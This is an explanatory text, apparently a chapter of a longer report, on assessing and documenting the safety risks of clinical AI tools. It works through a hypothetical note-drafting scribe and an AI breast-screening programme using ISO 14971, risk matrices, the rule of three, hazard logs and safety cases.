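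NHTSA, the US road safety agency, studied automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. One hazard it identified is that the system steers too far and takes the car out of the lane. The following ratings are illustrative, not the agency's. At motorway speed the resulting crash could easily kill someone, so severity is 3. Cars often travel at such speeds, so exposure is 4. A driver with both hands on the wheel can usually correct the steering, so controllability is 2. The sum is 9, so the engineers must develop the function to level C. If the car drives itself and the person inside is reading, the controllability rating rises to 3 and the sum to 10, so the function must be developed to level D.

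The level sets a target for the design. Lohn roughly equates level A with one failure in a million hours and level D with one in 100 million. The medical team estimated how often its tool goes wrong and worked towards the harm, whereas the car engineers start with the harm and work back to how rare the fault has to be. The car engineers' method is convenient early in a project, when nobody has a failure rate yet.

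Assessors choose the ratings by judgement, and the table then determines the level. In *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of safety engineers reviewed 3,000 assessments from the car industry and agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. That is good agreement, but the reviewers had trained together on the definitions and were checking existing work. Teams starting from nothing would probably differ more. A one-point difference in one rating is enough to move a hazard from level C to level D.

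### Why learned components are hard to score

In its lane-centring study, NHTSA considered faults in the electronics but excluded cases where the sensors and their software misread the road without any malfunction, for example in poor light. It noted that these cases need a separate analysis. Such errors are often the main concern for a learned component.

Engineers distinguish between random and systematic faults. A chip burning out is a random fault, and its maker can estimate the rate from records of similar chips. A systematic fault causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions arises, and otherwise stays hidden. The 2007 edition of ISO 14971 lists software failure among the events whose probability is very difficult to estimate, and says that experts have not agreed on a method. If there are no data and the harm could be severe, it recommends a reasonable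 worst-case estimate. Sometimes this means setting the probability to one and focusing on preventing the hazard or limiting the harm.

The team can do better than that with the note-drafting tool, because they can check a sample of drafts and count the errors. But the resulting error rate applies only to the mix of consultations in the sample. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 daily notes involve patients with an accent that was rare in the speech recogniser's training data. Each day, one of these notes has a wrong drug or dose, and so does one of the other 900. The overall rate is still 1 in 500, but it is 1 in 100 for the first group and 1 in 900 for everyone else. In a town where half the patients have that accent, the same software would have an error rate of about 1 in 180.

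This clustering also weakens redundancy, a common safeguard. Car engineers can sometimes meet level D with two level B components if the two are independent. A provider could run two speech recognisers and flag any dose they transcribe differently. But if both were trained on similar recordings, they may well make the same errors on the same patients' speech, and the comparison would miss those errors.

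Developers normally test a model on data they held back from training. Lohn points out that these data almost always come from the same collection as the training data, so the test contains few of the unfamiliar situations that arise in use. This problem doesn't depend on Lohn's error rates for image recognition, which are six years old and no longer matter much. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists the link between error rates in testing and in operation as an open challenge.

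Converting between units can also mislead. Lohn calculates that software examining ten images a second would have to get 99.999997 per cent of them right to average one error in a thousand hours. This treats every misread image as a failure of the whole system, which is too strict for a car that records the same pedestrian in dozens of successive images. But it would be just as wrong to assume that the next image will correct the error, since a model that misses a pedestrian once may miss the same pedestrian in every image.

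### The rule of three

Suppose the team checks *n* drafts against their recordings and finds no wrong drug or dose. The true rate may still be well above zero. If every draft has the same probability *p* of an error, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team needs the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

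Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a team finds no errors in *n* drafts, the upper limit of the error rate is 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 500, the team needs 3 × 500 = 1,500 drafts without an error. In one trial of an AI scribe, physicians checked 356 notes. Even if they had found no errors of a given type, the trial could not have supported a claim that the rate for that type was below about 1 in 120.

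To pass reliably, a tool needs a true error rate much lower than the claimed one. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 500, it will average three errors in 1,500 drafts and pass only one time in twenty. If its true rate is 1 in 15,000, it will pass about nine times in ten. If the sample contained one error, the team would need about 2,400 drafts to support the same claim.

The sample needed to measure a rare harm directly soon becomes impractically large. To show that no more than 1 note in 10,000 injures a patient, the team would have to follow up 30,000 patients and find no injuries. The team can measure P1 with far fewer notes, which is another reason to split the probability.

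The rule also assumes that the drafts are independent and representative. If all 1,500 come from a few clinicians in one quiet surgery, they are not independent, and the team learns little from them about a noisy surgery elsewhere. Even a representative sample can miss a problem that affects a small group. About 150 of the 1,500 drafts would involve patients with the unfamiliar accent, and if all 150 are clean, the upper limit for this group is still 1 in 50. To support 1 in 500 for them, the team needs 1,500 clean drafts from these patients' consultations alone.

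Using the upper limit also encourages providers to collect more data. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a provider who treats "no harm observed" as "no risk" has a reason to collect as little data as possible. Under the rule of three, a provider who checks only 30 drafts and finds no errors must still assume that up to one in ten could be wrong.

### Can a matrix rank risks wrongly?

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argues that risk matrices are much less trustworthy than they look. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. Matrices also give very different risks the same score. The NHS matrix, for example, gives a 3 both to an almost certain inconvenience for one patient and to a negligible chance of killing several.

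Cox's more serious criticism is that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, a matrix with two rows and two columns. In the version below, frequency and severity run from 0 to 1, and each counts as high above 0.5 and low otherwise. The risk is rated high if both are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

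| Risk | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 (high) | 0.10 (low) | 0.065 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | 0.140 | Low |
| C | 0.10 (low) | 0.65 (high) | 0.065 | Medium |

Risk B is more than twice as large as either of the others, but a manager who follows the matrix will deal with it last. In this example, frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, and any medium risk that fits this pattern is smaller than any low risk that does, so the manager would do better to choose at random. The pattern is artificially neat, but more severe harms are often less frequent, because organisations have usually worked hardest to make them rare.

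Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the same problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, as Cox would predict, but the matrix never put a real infection in a higher category than one with a larger calculated risk. That error appeared only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the trend. They conclude that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical effect in this case.

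Cox's example also treats the product of frequency and severity as the true size of a risk, which is debatable. On the blood study's scale, HIV has a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, giving a risk of 0.1. TT virus, which the researchers put in the mildest category, has a severity of 10 and a frequency of 0.3, giving a risk of 3. Few doctors would accept that TT virus is thirty times as important. The 2007 edition of ISO 14971 states that combining probability and severity does not have to mean multiplying them, and Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act puts severity first. Users may want a matrix to rank a rare death above a frequent nuisance, but they should decide this openly when they draw it up.

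*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessment, using ranges and probability distributions. This is better where good data exist, partly because a team can add up numerical risks but cannot work out how many "low" risks make a "medium" one. For many hazards of a new AI system, though, the distributions would be guesses, and the precise-looking result could mislead people as badly as a matrix would.

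Vatanpour and colleagues would still use the matrix to sort risks and start a discussion, but not to make the decision. They also describe a partial remedy from water safety planning in Alberta, where assessors score frequency and severity numerically and multiply the scores to place each risk in the matrix. The team working on the note-drafting tool could more simply record "0.1 harms a day if nobody corrects the drafts" beside the score, with the evidence for P1 and P2. Anyone who disagrees with the score can then see which number to challenge.

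## How are risks reduced, and who accepts what remains?

The hazard log for the note-drafting tool now lists the wrong drug or dose as causing 0.1 harms a day, or one every ten working days, if nobody corrects the drafts. The team has to reduce that rate, and somebody has to decide when it is low enough.

### The order of preference

Safety engineers choose controls in a set order. They first look for a design in which the hazardous situation cannot arise. If there isn't one, they add protective measures, and if those don't reduce the risk enough, they turn to warnings, instructions and training. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a white paper by the head of the group responsible for the standard, van Vroonhoven gives examples from hospital equipment. A machine whose live parts nobody can touch is safe by design, a cover or an alarm is a protective measure, and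 a high-voltage label is a warning.

The EU's AI Act follows much the same order. The current text of *Article 9*, on risk management, requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

The breast-screening examples below come from a Swedish hospital that Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025) studied in *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*.

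| Kind of control | Note-drafting tool | AI in breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Safer design | The tool copies doses from the prescribing record and never writes one from speech | The AI runs on a server inside the hospital, so images don't go to an outside cloud service |
| Protective measure | Software compares the doses in the signed note with the prescribing record | A flag in the image system sends women who report symptoms to a special list |
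| Information and training | A notice on every draft tells clinicians to check the doses | Staff learn to answer questions about AI, and the waiting room has information about it |

The provider of the note-drafting tool would prefer the safer design, in which the tool never writes a dose from speech and so cannot transcribe one incorrectly. But GPs often change a dose without issuing a new prescription, for example by telling a patient to take half a tablet for a week, and the note has to include the change. The provider therefore uses the protective measure instead.

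Warnings rank low because they leave the hazard in place. Every user has to read the warning, remember it and act on it each time, whereas a cover over a live wire works just as well when the user is tired.

Many AI products depend on human review, which has a similar weakness. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use AI scribes, points out that the reviewer must be competent at reviewing and must actually do the review, and that the published evidence covers neither condition. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* identifies automation bias, complacency, and a lack of time and training for fact-checking as obstacles.

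A compulsory signature is harder to count as a protective measure than an alarm. Van Vroonhoven includes alarms in that category, and both need a person to respond, but an alarm tells the person that something is wrong, while a clinician with a draft note has to find the error unaided, usually among many correct lines. Review is still worth having, because the clinician was in the room and may be the only one who can tell that the draft is wrong, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

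### Controls on the note-drafting tool

Suppose clinicians who review the drafts catch 80 per cent of wrong drugs and doses. The provider then adds the automatic check, which compares each signed note with the prescribing record and holds the note if they differ. The check catches 90 per cent of the errors that clinicians miss, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 a day.

| Controls | Errors that reach the record | Expected harm |
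|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | One in 10 days |
| Review catches 80% | 20% | One in 50 days |
| Review catches 80%, check catches 90% of the rest | 2% | One in 500 days |
| Review falls to 50%, check catches 90% of the rest | 5% | One in 200 days |

The last row shows what happens if clinicians read less carefully because they know the check is there. Harm is then two and a half times as frequent as the provider expected, but a quarter as frequent as with careful review and no check. Even if clinicians stopped reading, the check would limit harm to once every 100 days. These figures assume that the check catches the same share of errors however carefully clinicians read, which the provider would have to test.

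Van Vroonhoven discourages makers from estimating what the risk would be without a control that is always part of the design. That is sensible for a cover screwed onto a machine. But clinician review depends on a person's attention, and the top row of the table is useful because it shows what happens as that attention fades.

### Is the control there, and does it work?

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify that each risk control has been put in place and that it is effective. A warning notice can appear on every draft and still be ineffective because nobody reads it.

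Engineers would confirm that the automatic check runs on every note at every practice, including notes that a clinician reopens and edits. They would then test it on notes with known errors and count how many it holds.

Clinician review is harder to test. The system's records can show that every note was signed, but not that anyone read it. The provider already has one possible measure, the share of each draft that clinicians change, but it is ambiguous by itself because clinicians make few changes both when a draft is good and when they haven't read it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* analysed a vendor-supplied figure of this kind alongside the physicians' own ratings.

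A better test is to plant errors in drafts of simulated consultations. If clinicians catch 80 out of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 71 to 87 per cent, which corresponds to between one harm every 35 days and one every 75. The test will probably overestimate the catch rate, because people tend to read more carefully when they know they are being tested than they do during busy routine work. The provider should repeat the test after some months of use, when clinicians have had time to get used to good drafts.

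### Controls can create hazards

The maker must also confirm that the controls don't introduce new risks or make other risks worse. The automatic check could do both. When a GP tells a patient to halve a dose without issuing a new prescription, the note is right and the prescribing record is out of date. The software holds the note and queries the dose, and a GP in a hurry may "correct" it to the old one. If false queries are frequent, GPs will learn to dismiss queries without reading them, including when the error is real.

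Less careful reading also affects errors that the check doesn't look for, such as a missing allergy. Suppose these other errors together would also cause 0.1 harms a day if nobody corrected them.

| Controls | Harms a day from wrong drugs and doses | Harms a day from other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review at 80%, no check | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 (one in 25 days) |
| Review at 80%, with check | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.022 (one in 45 days) |
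| Review at 50%, with check | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.055 (one in 18 days) |

In the last row, the check cuts the risk it was meant to reduce to a quarter of its earlier level, but patients are worse off overall. On these figures, adding the check does more harm than good if the review rate drops below about 64 per cent. This assumes that clinicians read the whole note less carefully. If they only stop looking at the doses, the other errors stay at 0.020 and the check is a clear improvement. A team that looked only at the hazard log's entry for wrong doses would not notice the difference between these two cases.

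### AI in breast screening

Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm used to have two radiologists read each screening mammogram, and it replaced one of them with AI. Gerigoorian and colleagues describe how the hospital prepared. Two engineering students with no previous part in the project ran sessions with ten members of staff: three radiologists, three radiographers, and people from IT, operations, finance and another AI project. The sessions covered eight areas of risk, from patient safety to law and money, with questions such as what could go wrong if AI replaced the radiologist. In the group sessions, participants wrote down their ideas before discussing them, to avoid influencing each other. Two outside experts, one on security and machine learning and one on how people work with computers, gave interviews.

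This produced a list of 87 risks, which the researchers cut to 23 by merging duplicates and dropping the less relevant ones. The study's lead investigator, the head physician of the department and the IT manager then discussed what to do about each risk. They kept the 51 actions that all three thought were effective and feasible.

The actions fell into seven themes: internal communication, diagnostic quality assurance, education, external communication, vendor management, legal assistance and IT security. Most of them involve informing people, training them, monitoring the system or dealing with outside organisations. Few change the technical set-up, and one that does, the flag for women with symptoms, still depends on a radiographer remembering to set it.

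A hospital buys a finished product and cannot redesign the model, so most of the controls it can use are low in the order of preference. In England, makers of health software may leave some controls to the organisations that use it. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the maker must tell these organisations which controls it has transferred, and they must assess and implement them. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report* classes 9 of its 34 potential hazards as implementation issues. If the organisations using the software do not act on such issues, the risks remain, even though the maker's paperwork is complete.

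Some of the Swedish actions could also work against each other. The hospital planned to reassure the remaining radiologist, who now carries more of the responsibility, by sharing evidence of how well the AI performs. But the staff had identified excessive trust in the AI as a risk, and this evidence could well increase it. Still, the researchers recommend tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI, which might reveal the problem.

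Gerigoorian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether any of the 51 actions work. The agreement of three people who had helped plan the project is weak evidence that they do. The study is more useful as a list of what a hospital should consider. Only 4 of the 23 risks were classed mainly as patient safety, but many of the others could still harm patients, for instance if a software update made the AI less accurate.

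### Judging each risk and the whole

With the controls in place, the team estimates each risk again. If a residual risk is still too high, the team looks for more controls. If no further control is practicable, ISO 14971 allows the maker to argue that the benefits outweigh that risk. If the benefits don't outweigh it, the maker has to change the device, abandon it, or restrict its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients.

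The team must also judge the overall residual risk, because acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If the log contains 40 hazards that are each expected to cause one harm in 500 days, the tool can be expected to harm someone every 12 or 13 days, which is nearly as bad as the wrong-dose hazard with no controls. Van Vroonhoven also mentions the case where one control serves two separate risks. Clinician review of the drafts is an extreme example, since it is a control in almost every row of the log, and one tired clinician weakens that control in all of those rows at once.

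The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 changed how device makers judge overall residual risk. Previously, they compared it with the acceptability criteria, though it was unclear which ones to use, and considered benefits only if the risk didn't meet them. Now they weigh the risk against the benefits from the start, using a method they must set out in advance in the risk management plan. They must also tell users about any significant residual risks. Unlike a warning, which tells a clinician what to do, this disclosure doesn't count as a control. It describes what may happen so that the clinician can decide whether to use the device for a particular patient.

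### What counts as acceptable?

The simplest test of whether a remaining risk is acceptable is a fixed threshold. In the *Clinical Referral* safety case, all 11 referral-specific hazards had residual risk scores of 2 or less, so the assessors treated them as broadly acceptable. Anyone can apply or check such a rule. But a team can easily get under the threshold by splitting one hazard into several smaller ones, and the score also depends on whether the team counts per note or per year. Van Vroonhoven warns that a risk chart alone doesn't provide acceptability criteria, which must also account for regulations, standards and the concerns of those affected.

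Another test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The team keeps adding controls until the next one would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth. Suppose the note-drafting tool causes one wrong-dose harm in 200 days, or 1.25 a year. The practices could have a second clinician read all 250,000 notes. At two minutes each, this would take more than 8,000 hours a year, the work of about five full-time clinicians, to prevent at most one or two injuries from which the patients would soon recover. Those clinicians would do more good by seeing patients. But if a cheap change to the software would prevent half of these injuries, the provider would have to make it under ALARP, even if the risk were already below a threshold.

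Some regulators have thought ALARP too lenient. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, recount how the European Commission insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risks "as far as possible", regardless of economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that makers no longer knew where to stop, because they could always do more. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a standard nobody can meet encourages people to hide their reasoning. They prefer an open test of reasonableness that considers the likelihood and severity of the harm, the cost of precautions, and how far the precautions would make the system less useful.

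While the AI Act was being drafted, the European Parliament wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final text omits both "reasonably" and an earlier phrase, "as far as possible". Lawyers disagree about what the remaining wording requires. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable residual risk to ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), but the Act doesn't mention ALARP.

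Teams can also compare the system with existing practice. If notes that clinicians type themselves led to one wrong-dose harm in 100 days, the note-drafting tool would pass at one in 200 days and fail at one in 50. The Stockholm hospital had good evidence of this kind from an earlier trial there, in which one radiologist working with AI found more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled fewer healthy women. But an average can improve while some people do worse. The staff didn't know how well the AI would perform on women with breast implants, for example, and wanted that tested separately. The comparison is also too easy to pass where existing practice is poor.

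Finally, the team can weigh benefit against risk. In the heart clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, documentation time per outpatient visit fell by about 30 per cent, and doctors made more eye contact with their patients. ISO 14971 counts better patient management as a benefit, so some of this would qualify. If a tool is of little use, its risk may be unacceptable even after the provider has done everything feasible to reduce it. But the people who benefit may not be the people at risk. For example, a tool might get a clinician home half an hour earlier but put the wrong dose in a patient's record.

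The four tests can disagree, and a team that chooses among them after seeing the results can justify almost anything. The plan therefore has to state the criteria before the assessment starts.

### Who decides?

Under ISO 14971, top management sets the policy from which the acceptability criteria follow, and people with the appropriate authority sign the final report. The designers don't accept the risk on their own, partly because they have usually spent months on the product and want to see it released. More fundamentally, testing can show whether the automatic check catches 90 per cent of errors, but not whether one injury in 200 days is acceptable in exchange for shorter evenings at the computer. That depends on how much people value each, and on who is injured and who gets the shorter evenings.

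Some settings that look technical involve value judgements. The breast-screening AI gives each examination a score, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which it flags a woman for further discussion. A higher threshold means the AI misses more cancers, while a lower one means more healthy women go through unnecessary follow-up. An engineer can plot this trade-off, but choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms are worth one cancer found early. Gerigoorian and colleagues call for national guidelines on this choice.

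Providers currently have much of the say over which remaining risks are acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard requires them to set objective criteria but doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that companies lack the legitimacy to make such judgements alone, and want detailed guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected. Companies could reply that they know their systems best and that consultation is slow. Their knowledge is a good reason for them to estimate the risks, but neither point gives them special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

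For the note-drafting tool, the provider's management accepts the product's residual risk. Each practice then accepts the risk of using the tool with its own staff and patients. The clinician signs every note and is responsible for what it says, but usually has no part in setting the criteria. Patients may be injured, but they do not sign anything to accept the risk.

### Fundamental rights

The AI Act also applies this scheme to fundamental rights, where it fits less well. Engineers can add up injuries and compare them with benefits, but rights exist partly to protect individuals from this kind of trade-off. If a recruitment tool rejects people because of their ethnicity, the employer cannot make up for it by filling vacancies faster, and the discrimination is unlawful even if it is rare.

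Averages also hide differences in risk between groups. In the earlier example, wrong drugs and doses were nine times as common in the notes of patients with an unfamiliar accent. If review and the automatic check work equally well for everyone, they cut both groups' risk by the same proportion, so the ratio stays at nine to one. The overall residual risk might pass all four tests while one group of patients still gets a much worse service. A provider could also reduce the total risk by improving the recogniser only for the majority, which would widen the gap between the groups.

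Rights can also conflict. To find out whether the recogniser fails particular groups, the provider needs to know which patients belong to them, but collecting data on ethnicity or first language intrudes on patients' privacy. Discrimination and loss of privacy can't be measured in a common unit. CEN-CENELEC's draft has a separate annex on acceptability criteria for rights, but someone still has to decide how much intrusion is justified to detect how much discrimination, and a provider's safety engineers have no special expertise in making that decision.

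## What documents record the assessment?

The team has now made dozens of judgements about the note-drafting tool, from how badly a wrong dose could hurt someone to whether an automatic check is worth its side effects. The practice manager who is thinking of adopting the tool and the engineer who will change the software next year weren't there for any of them, so they can only check what the team wrote down.

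In the English health service, the record consists mainly of five documents. The table follows the *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) that TEWV, an NHS mental health trust, uses to assess the software it adopts.

| Document | Contents | Who writes or keeps it | Main readers | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Scope, people, planned work and the criteria for accepting risk | The clinical risk management team | The project team | After a major change or incident, and at a yearly review |
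| Hazard log | Each hazard with its causes, controls and risk | The Clinical Safety Officer | The project team | Throughout the life of the system |
| Safety case report | The argument that the system is safe enough to use, with the main evidence | The Clinical Safety Officer | The managers who decide whether to go live | After a change or serious incident, and at least yearly |
| Incident log | Each safety incident, its history and how staff resolved it | The Clinical Safety Officer | The same officer and the chief clinical information officer, at least monthly | With each incident |
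| Risk management file | All of the above, or directions to where they are | The Clinical Safety Officer | Auditors and later staff | Throughout the life of the system |

The provider keeps one set of these documents, and each organisation that uses the tool keeps its own, which builds on the provider's. TEWV refuses to contract with suppliers who can't show that they follow the safety standard or will do so in time. But its staff ask for the supplier's hazard log and safety case report only after signing the contract, when the trust has lost much of its power to insist on changes.

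Small practices can share the work. The NHSE SW AVT programme's *System-level and pilot approach to clinical risk management for primary care* (2023) is for practices in south-west England that want to pilot AI scribes. It provides a log of known hazards, a template for hazards they discover during the pilot, and a short document in which each practice records its own controls. A practice that relies on another group's pilot should explain why in writing, and its partners remain accountable for any harm.

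### An entry in the hazard log

One published NHS hazard log has columns for the hazard's name and description, its potential clinical impact, possible causes, existing controls, the risk before new measures, and the proposed mitigations. NHS England plans to publish example logs for AI scribes during 2026 and 2027. The entry below uses similar headings and, like the tool, is invented. It covers all the practices together and gives likelihoods per year.

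| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The signed note contains a wrong drug or dose |
| Causes | (1) The recogniser mishears a word. (2) The language model alters a dose. (3) The clinician signs in a hurry. (4) The link sends an earlier version of the note to the record. |
| Effect on the patient | A later prescriber relies on the note, and the patient takes the wrong medicine and suffers a severe injury, with recovery expected in the short term |
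| Existing control | The clinician who held the consultation reviews and signs each draft |
| Initial risk | Considerable severity, very high likelihood (about 5 harms a year): score 4 |
| Added controls | (A) Software compares doses in the signed note with the prescribing record and holds the note if they differ. (B) Software reads the note back from the record and compares it with the signed version. |
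| Evidence that the controls are in place | Test of A and B at every practice, including on reopened notes |
| Evidence that they work | Clinicians caught 80 of 100 planted errors. A held 180 of 200 notes with planted errors. B detected all 50 altered notes. |
| Residual risk | Considerable severity, medium likelihood (about 1 harm in 2 years): score 3 |
| Other options | A second reader would need more than 8,000 hours a year. Highlighting uncertain doses did not help clinicians catch more errors in a trial. |
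| Owner | The provider's head of product |
| Approval | The Clinical Safety Officer approved the entry, and the provider's management accepted the residual risk, for model version 4.1 only |

The severity and likelihood categories come from the NHS and also appear in the *UK Core Hazard Log*, a published log for a format health systems use to exchange data. Under the NHS rules, a team may accept a risk rated 3 only if reducing it further is impractical, so the team has to record in the entry what else it considered.

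One harm in two years means roughly a 40 per cent chance of at least one in any given year, which fits "medium" likelihood, defined by the NHS as "possible". If clinicians start to catch only half of the errors, that chance rises to about 70 per cent and the likelihood becomes "high", but the score is still 3, so anyone who looked only at the scores would miss the change.

TEWV rates each hazard by its typical case because almost any hazard in health software could kill someone in extraordinary circumstances. This keeps the log usable, but some drugs are deadly at the wrong dose in ordinary circumstances. The team should therefore list fatal errors separately in the log, where even a "very low" likelihood scores 2.

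"Existing controls" is a confusing heading. Safehand's *review of the dcb 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by a consultancy that teaches courses on the subject, traces the problem to NHS guidance that defines these controls as measures "currently in place". Read literally, this definition makes the dose check an existing control as soon as the provider installs it. The initial risk then equals the residual risk, so a later engineer might conclude that the check achieves nothing. Safehand counts as existing only what is already present in the clinical setting, given the product's intended use, and treats everything else as added. Clinician review counts as existing under this convention because the tool's intended purpose requires it.

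### Traceability

The documents should provide what engineers call traceability, so that a reader can follow each hazard to its controls, each control to its evidence, and each residual risk to the person who accepted it.

TEWV requires controls for each cause of a hazard, not just for the hazard as a whole. This requirement led the team to add the note-drafting tool's second control. The dose check runs before the note goes to the record, so it can't catch a faulty link that then sends an earlier version. A team that matched the check only to the hazard "wrong drug or dose" could easily overlook this gap.

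Tracing also works backwards. If a new test finds that clinicians catch 60 per cent of planted errors instead of 80, the team has to find all the entries that rely on the old figure and estimate their risks again. And if an engineer wants to speed up the software by removing the read-back, they can check the log to see which hazard the read-back controls.

Inconsistent wording alone can make it unclear whether a residual risk is acceptable. TEWV's rules allow a project to proceed if a residual risk is "Low" or "Moderate", or if it is "Significant" and as low as reasonably practicable. But its matrix uses numbers from 1 to 5 with different descriptions, and uses "Significant" for a degree of harm. Most staff could probably guess what the trust intended, but they shouldn't have to when deciding whether a system may go live.

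Decisions also need dates and version numbers. The safety report for the *Clinical Referral Information Standard* (2019) begins with a table of six versions written over eight weeks. The first was adapted from an earlier project's hazard log, and later ones followed a safety meeting and feedback from a second Clinical Safety Officer. Reusing an old log saves time, but the new team may repeat its omissions.

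### Design documents, test reports and model cards

A design document for the tool would explain how the dose check works, and a test report would state that it held 180 of 200 notes. There may also be a model card, a short document in which developers describe a model's purpose, training data, test scores and known limitations. The team needs all of these as evidence, but none of them shows what that result means for patients, which depends on the rest of the risk estimate, such as how often drafts are wrong.

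A system can also do well in tests without helping the people who use it. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, plan a safety case for software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. They cite a Danish study in which the software recognised cardiac arrests better than the operators, but the operators did not improve significantly with its help. Most research on clinical summaries has also assessed only performance. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a scoping review, found that six studies, a fifth of the total, analysed failures, and only one examined risks to patients.

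Test results also depend on how the testers count errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models check the notes for errors. They found at least one verified error in 31.3 per cent of the 565 notes. Two clinicians who checked samples of the verified errors agreed with 32 out of 33. But when one of the models reviewed a sample of suspected errors, it confirmed 9.3 per cent under a strict instruction and 79.0 per cent under a lenient one. The team's estimate that 1 draft in 500 has a wrong drug or dose therefore means little unless the file also contains the rule for what counts as wrong.

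### From the log to a safety case

A hazard log alone cannot show that the list of hazards is complete or that the combined risks are acceptable. The safety case has to include an argument for both. Sujan and colleagues contrast this kind of risk-based argument with a compliance-based one, which treats a technology as safe if its makers followed particular technical standards.

The argument consists of claims, the reasoning behind them, and the evidence on which the reasoning depends. A short version for the note-drafting tool might look like this:

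| Claim | Reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is acceptably safe for its intended purpose | The team looked for hazards systematically, controlled them, and judged what remained against criteria it had set beforehand | The three claims below |
| The team has found the foreseeable hazards | Methods with different starting points are unlikely to miss the same hazard | Records of the HAZOP, FMEA and STPA, including who took part |
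| Wrong drugs and doses cause about one harm in two years | An error has to get past both the clinician and the check, and only 1 in 20 of those that do causes harm | Drafts compared with recordings; tests with planted errors; clinicians' judgement of the 1 in 20 |
| The benefits outweigh the overall residual risk | The tool gives clinicians more time for patients, and the expected injuries are few | Measurements of time saved; the residual risks of all the hazards together |

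Writing out the reasoning makes it easier to challenge. Three methods can miss the same hazard if the same people apply them. The third claim assumes that clinicians still read as carefully after the provider adds the check, but the log entry contains no evidence for this. A reviewer could reasonably refuse to accept the claim until the provider repeats the planted-error test with the check switched on.

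The evidence also has to fit the claim. The cardiac arrest software would have to understand calls in Welsh as well as English, but there are few Welsh recordings of such calls to train it on. Sujan and colleagues therefore want the developer to argue specifically, with evidence, that the software can handle Welsh calls.

NHS England defines a safety case as a structured argument that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for release. The word "compelling" may lead authors to look only for supporting evidence, and safety cases have misled people before. Sujan and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, making a system's risks explicit. TEWV tries to keep the safety case's author, the Clinical Safety Officer, independent by not setting them delivery targets that might conflict with objective advice.

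Readers also need to know the limits of what the safety argument covers. NHS Digital published a safety case report for a guide to building interfaces for clinical decision software. The report covers the guide but not the interfaces that companies build with it, and NHS Digital's safety group did not take on any risk through its endorsement.

### When does the team reopen the assessment?

The provider's management accepted the risk of a wrong dose with version 4.1 of the model. A new version could change how often drafts are wrong, so the team has to compare a fresh sample of drafts with recordings. The team should also repeat the planted-error test, because the new version's mistakes may look more plausible and be harder to catch. The estimate that 1 uncorrected error in 20 causes harm can probably stand, unless the new errors involve more dangerous drugs or doses.

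The practices can reopen their assessments only if they know about the update. NHS England has written to NHS organisations asking them to make sure their contracts let them address new risks when the AI model changes. But Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version identifier for any of the three products they tested, so they had to date their results instead. Without a version identifier, a practice cannot tell whether last year's evidence still applies to the software it is using.

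A new use can add hazards even if the software stays the same. The provider intended the tool for face-to-face consultations, but a practice might start using it for telephone appointments. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. The log would need a new entry for this hazard. If the practice began to use the tool for children, the existing entry would also need new figures, because a child may be less able to tolerate a wrong dose.

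After an incident, TEWV's Clinical Safety Officer considers whether it reveals a new hazard or cause, changes the level of a known risk, or shows that a control is less effective than the trust assumed. If the incident makes a material difference, the officer may need to reissue the hazard log and the safety case report. NHS England also wants practices to tell the manufacturer and report the incident nationally, because other practices may have the same problem.

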